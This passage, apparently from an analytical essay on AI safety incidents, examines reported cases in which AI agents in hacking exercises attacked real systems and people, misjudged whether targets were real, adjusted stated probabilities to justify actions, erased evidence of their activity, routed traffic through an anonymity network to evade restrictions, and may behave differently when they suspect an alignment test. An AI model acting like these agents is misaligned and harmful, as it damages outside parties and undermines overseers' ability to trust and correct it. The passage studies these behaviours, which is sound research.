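The incidents are better evidence of how agents behave under pressure to finish a task than of hidden aims. Anthropic calls the behaviour misaligned, but found no goals beyond the assigned tasks. AISI (2026) also treats it as a failure of alignment, which it defines broadly enough to include respecting the limits a model has been given. But these agents are doubtful examples of misaligned models in the narrower sense of models with aims of their own, because there is no evidence that they had any.

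Outside experts disagreed about how to read AISI's findings. In *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, Stokel-Walker quotes Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." Marius Hobbhahn, head of Apollo Research, which studies scheming, was more worried because agents from several developers had repeatedly taken unauthorised routes that looked useful, even though the developers had strong commercial reasons to prevent this.

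### What the agents misjudged

Mythos 5's clearest mistake in Anthropic's test was about whether its surroundings were real. Anthropic showed other copies of the model each piece of evidence from the run separately, and they judged that 79% of it came from real systems. During the run, Mythos 5 clearly described only about 1% as real. It described 72% as part of the simulation and didn't address whether the rest was real. So it described at least half of the evidence as simulated when other copies judged that same evidence to be real.

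Part of this difference is reasonable. The testers had told Mythos 5 that it was in a simulation, and the copies saw each item without that context. Anthropic noted in its first account, in July, that hacking exercises often include realistic details, so a realistic target isn't clear evidence of a real one. But Mythos 5 also admitted doubt less often as it went on. Soon after it committed to its plan, it acknowledged possible real-world effects in up to about 88% of its answers to follow-up questions, but fewer than 200 actions later it did so in about 15%.

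The model also changed its stated probabilities to suit what it was already doing. In one follow-up test, it gave a 5% chance that its target was real. When asked why it was going ahead anyway, it called the figure "a lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1–2% without any new evidence. It admitted possible harm 27% of the time when told that its answer was a private note the operators wouldn't read, compared with 13% otherwise.

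In July, Anthropic said the models were acting on a false belief. By September, it thought it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said. Its tools for reading the model's internal activity had found weak but inconclusive signs of unspoken doubt. This gives some support to the objection that a model may state one estimate and hold another.

Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. When asked, it correctly said that the company was real 89% of the time, but 75% of the time it also said that it had permission to access the system. On average, it gave a 25% chance that the company had nothing to do with the exercise, and it attacked anyway. When Anthropic asked who had given permission, the model conceded every time that its actions weren't allowed, but it rarely raised the question itself.

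Even a correct answer often didn't change what a model did. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the attack on the open-source project in a simulation. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to include up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise. With about four pieces, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that the attack would be harmful and out of bounds. With all 16, it still attacked in every replay. Adding a section instructing it not to attack reduced the attacks to three in 25 replays.

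Five other models also frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. Only 11% to 57% of the attacking runs, depending on the model, contained any explicit reasoning about such harm.

Reminders also became less effective within a few turns. In Anthropic's replays, Mythos 5 stopped at once 90% of the time if the latest message told it to stay within the task's limits, but only 40% of the time if that message had come three turns earlier. A model that had read about its own overconfidence might likewise soon stop correcting for it, though a reminder about rules isn't the same as a correction to an estimate.

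### Odds the agents may never have weighed

These mistakes are weak evidence about whether a model can tell which plans would fail. The investigators asked agents whether their targets were real, whether they had permission and whether anyone might be harmed. The answers don't include the agents' estimates of their odds of success, so they can't be used to measure overconfidence.

The failed attacks don't show overconfidence either, because an agent that knew its odds exactly could have behaved the same way. An agent that believes it is in an exercise loses little by getting caught. In the rule for choosing between acting and waiting, getting caught is then worth about as much as waiting, so the break-even chance of success is close to zero. A contestant in a hacking exercise can sensibly try an idea with a 5% chance of working, and then try another.

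In two of the incidents, the agent recognised that it couldn't complete its task. The early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable, saw that the task was now impossible and tried to quit, but the command for ending the task didn't work. It tried to quit seven more times during the run and attacked outside systems between attempts. The internal research model also lost its target partway through. When Anthropic replayed that moment with instructions that allowed the model to end the task without a penalty, it ended the task within four turns every time. A missing target is an easy sign of failure to spot, but in both cases the agent attacked because it had no way to stop, not because it was overconfident.

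AISI's most serious case comes closer to a covert plan, because the agent tried to avoid exposure. When someone publicly challenged its code, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered coming back under a new identity. It also routed traffic through an anonymity network to get around restrictions on the site, and this traffic alerted AISI's security team. If the agent had been hiding from AISI, it would have badly misjudged the risk of detection. But the evidence only shows that it tried to deceive outsiders, and AISI couldn't establish when it understood that its actions were real, or to what extent it thought it was in a fictional test.

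Researchers could get better evidence from simulated versions of these incidents. Before each attack, they could ask the agent how likely the attack was to work and how likely someone was to notice, then compare both estimates with what happened. They would also have to penalize getting caught, for example by ending the task and taking away the points already earned. If the agent attacked just as often when its stated odds were poor and the penalty was large, its estimates probably weren't guiding its decisions.

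The incidents are relevant to the argument about mutineers because agents have now deceived people and broken into real systems well before any AI could take over, much as the sceptic expected. But these agents were pursuing assigned tasks, and mostly described their surroundings as part of an exercise while doing so. The mutiny argument is about an AI that has its own aims, understands its position and has a reason to wait.

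Evidence from newer models is mixed. In Anthropic's simulated hacking tasks, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. But AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found a higher rate of unauthorised attacks in that model than in two earlier OpenAI models.

Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked in AISI's replays of the July incident. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because it more often reasoned that it might be in a test of its alignment. A model hiding its misalignment would also hold back in such a test. Anthropic searched roughly 481 million records for incidents like its four and found no others as serious, but such a search would miss any agent that judged its chances to be poor and waited.
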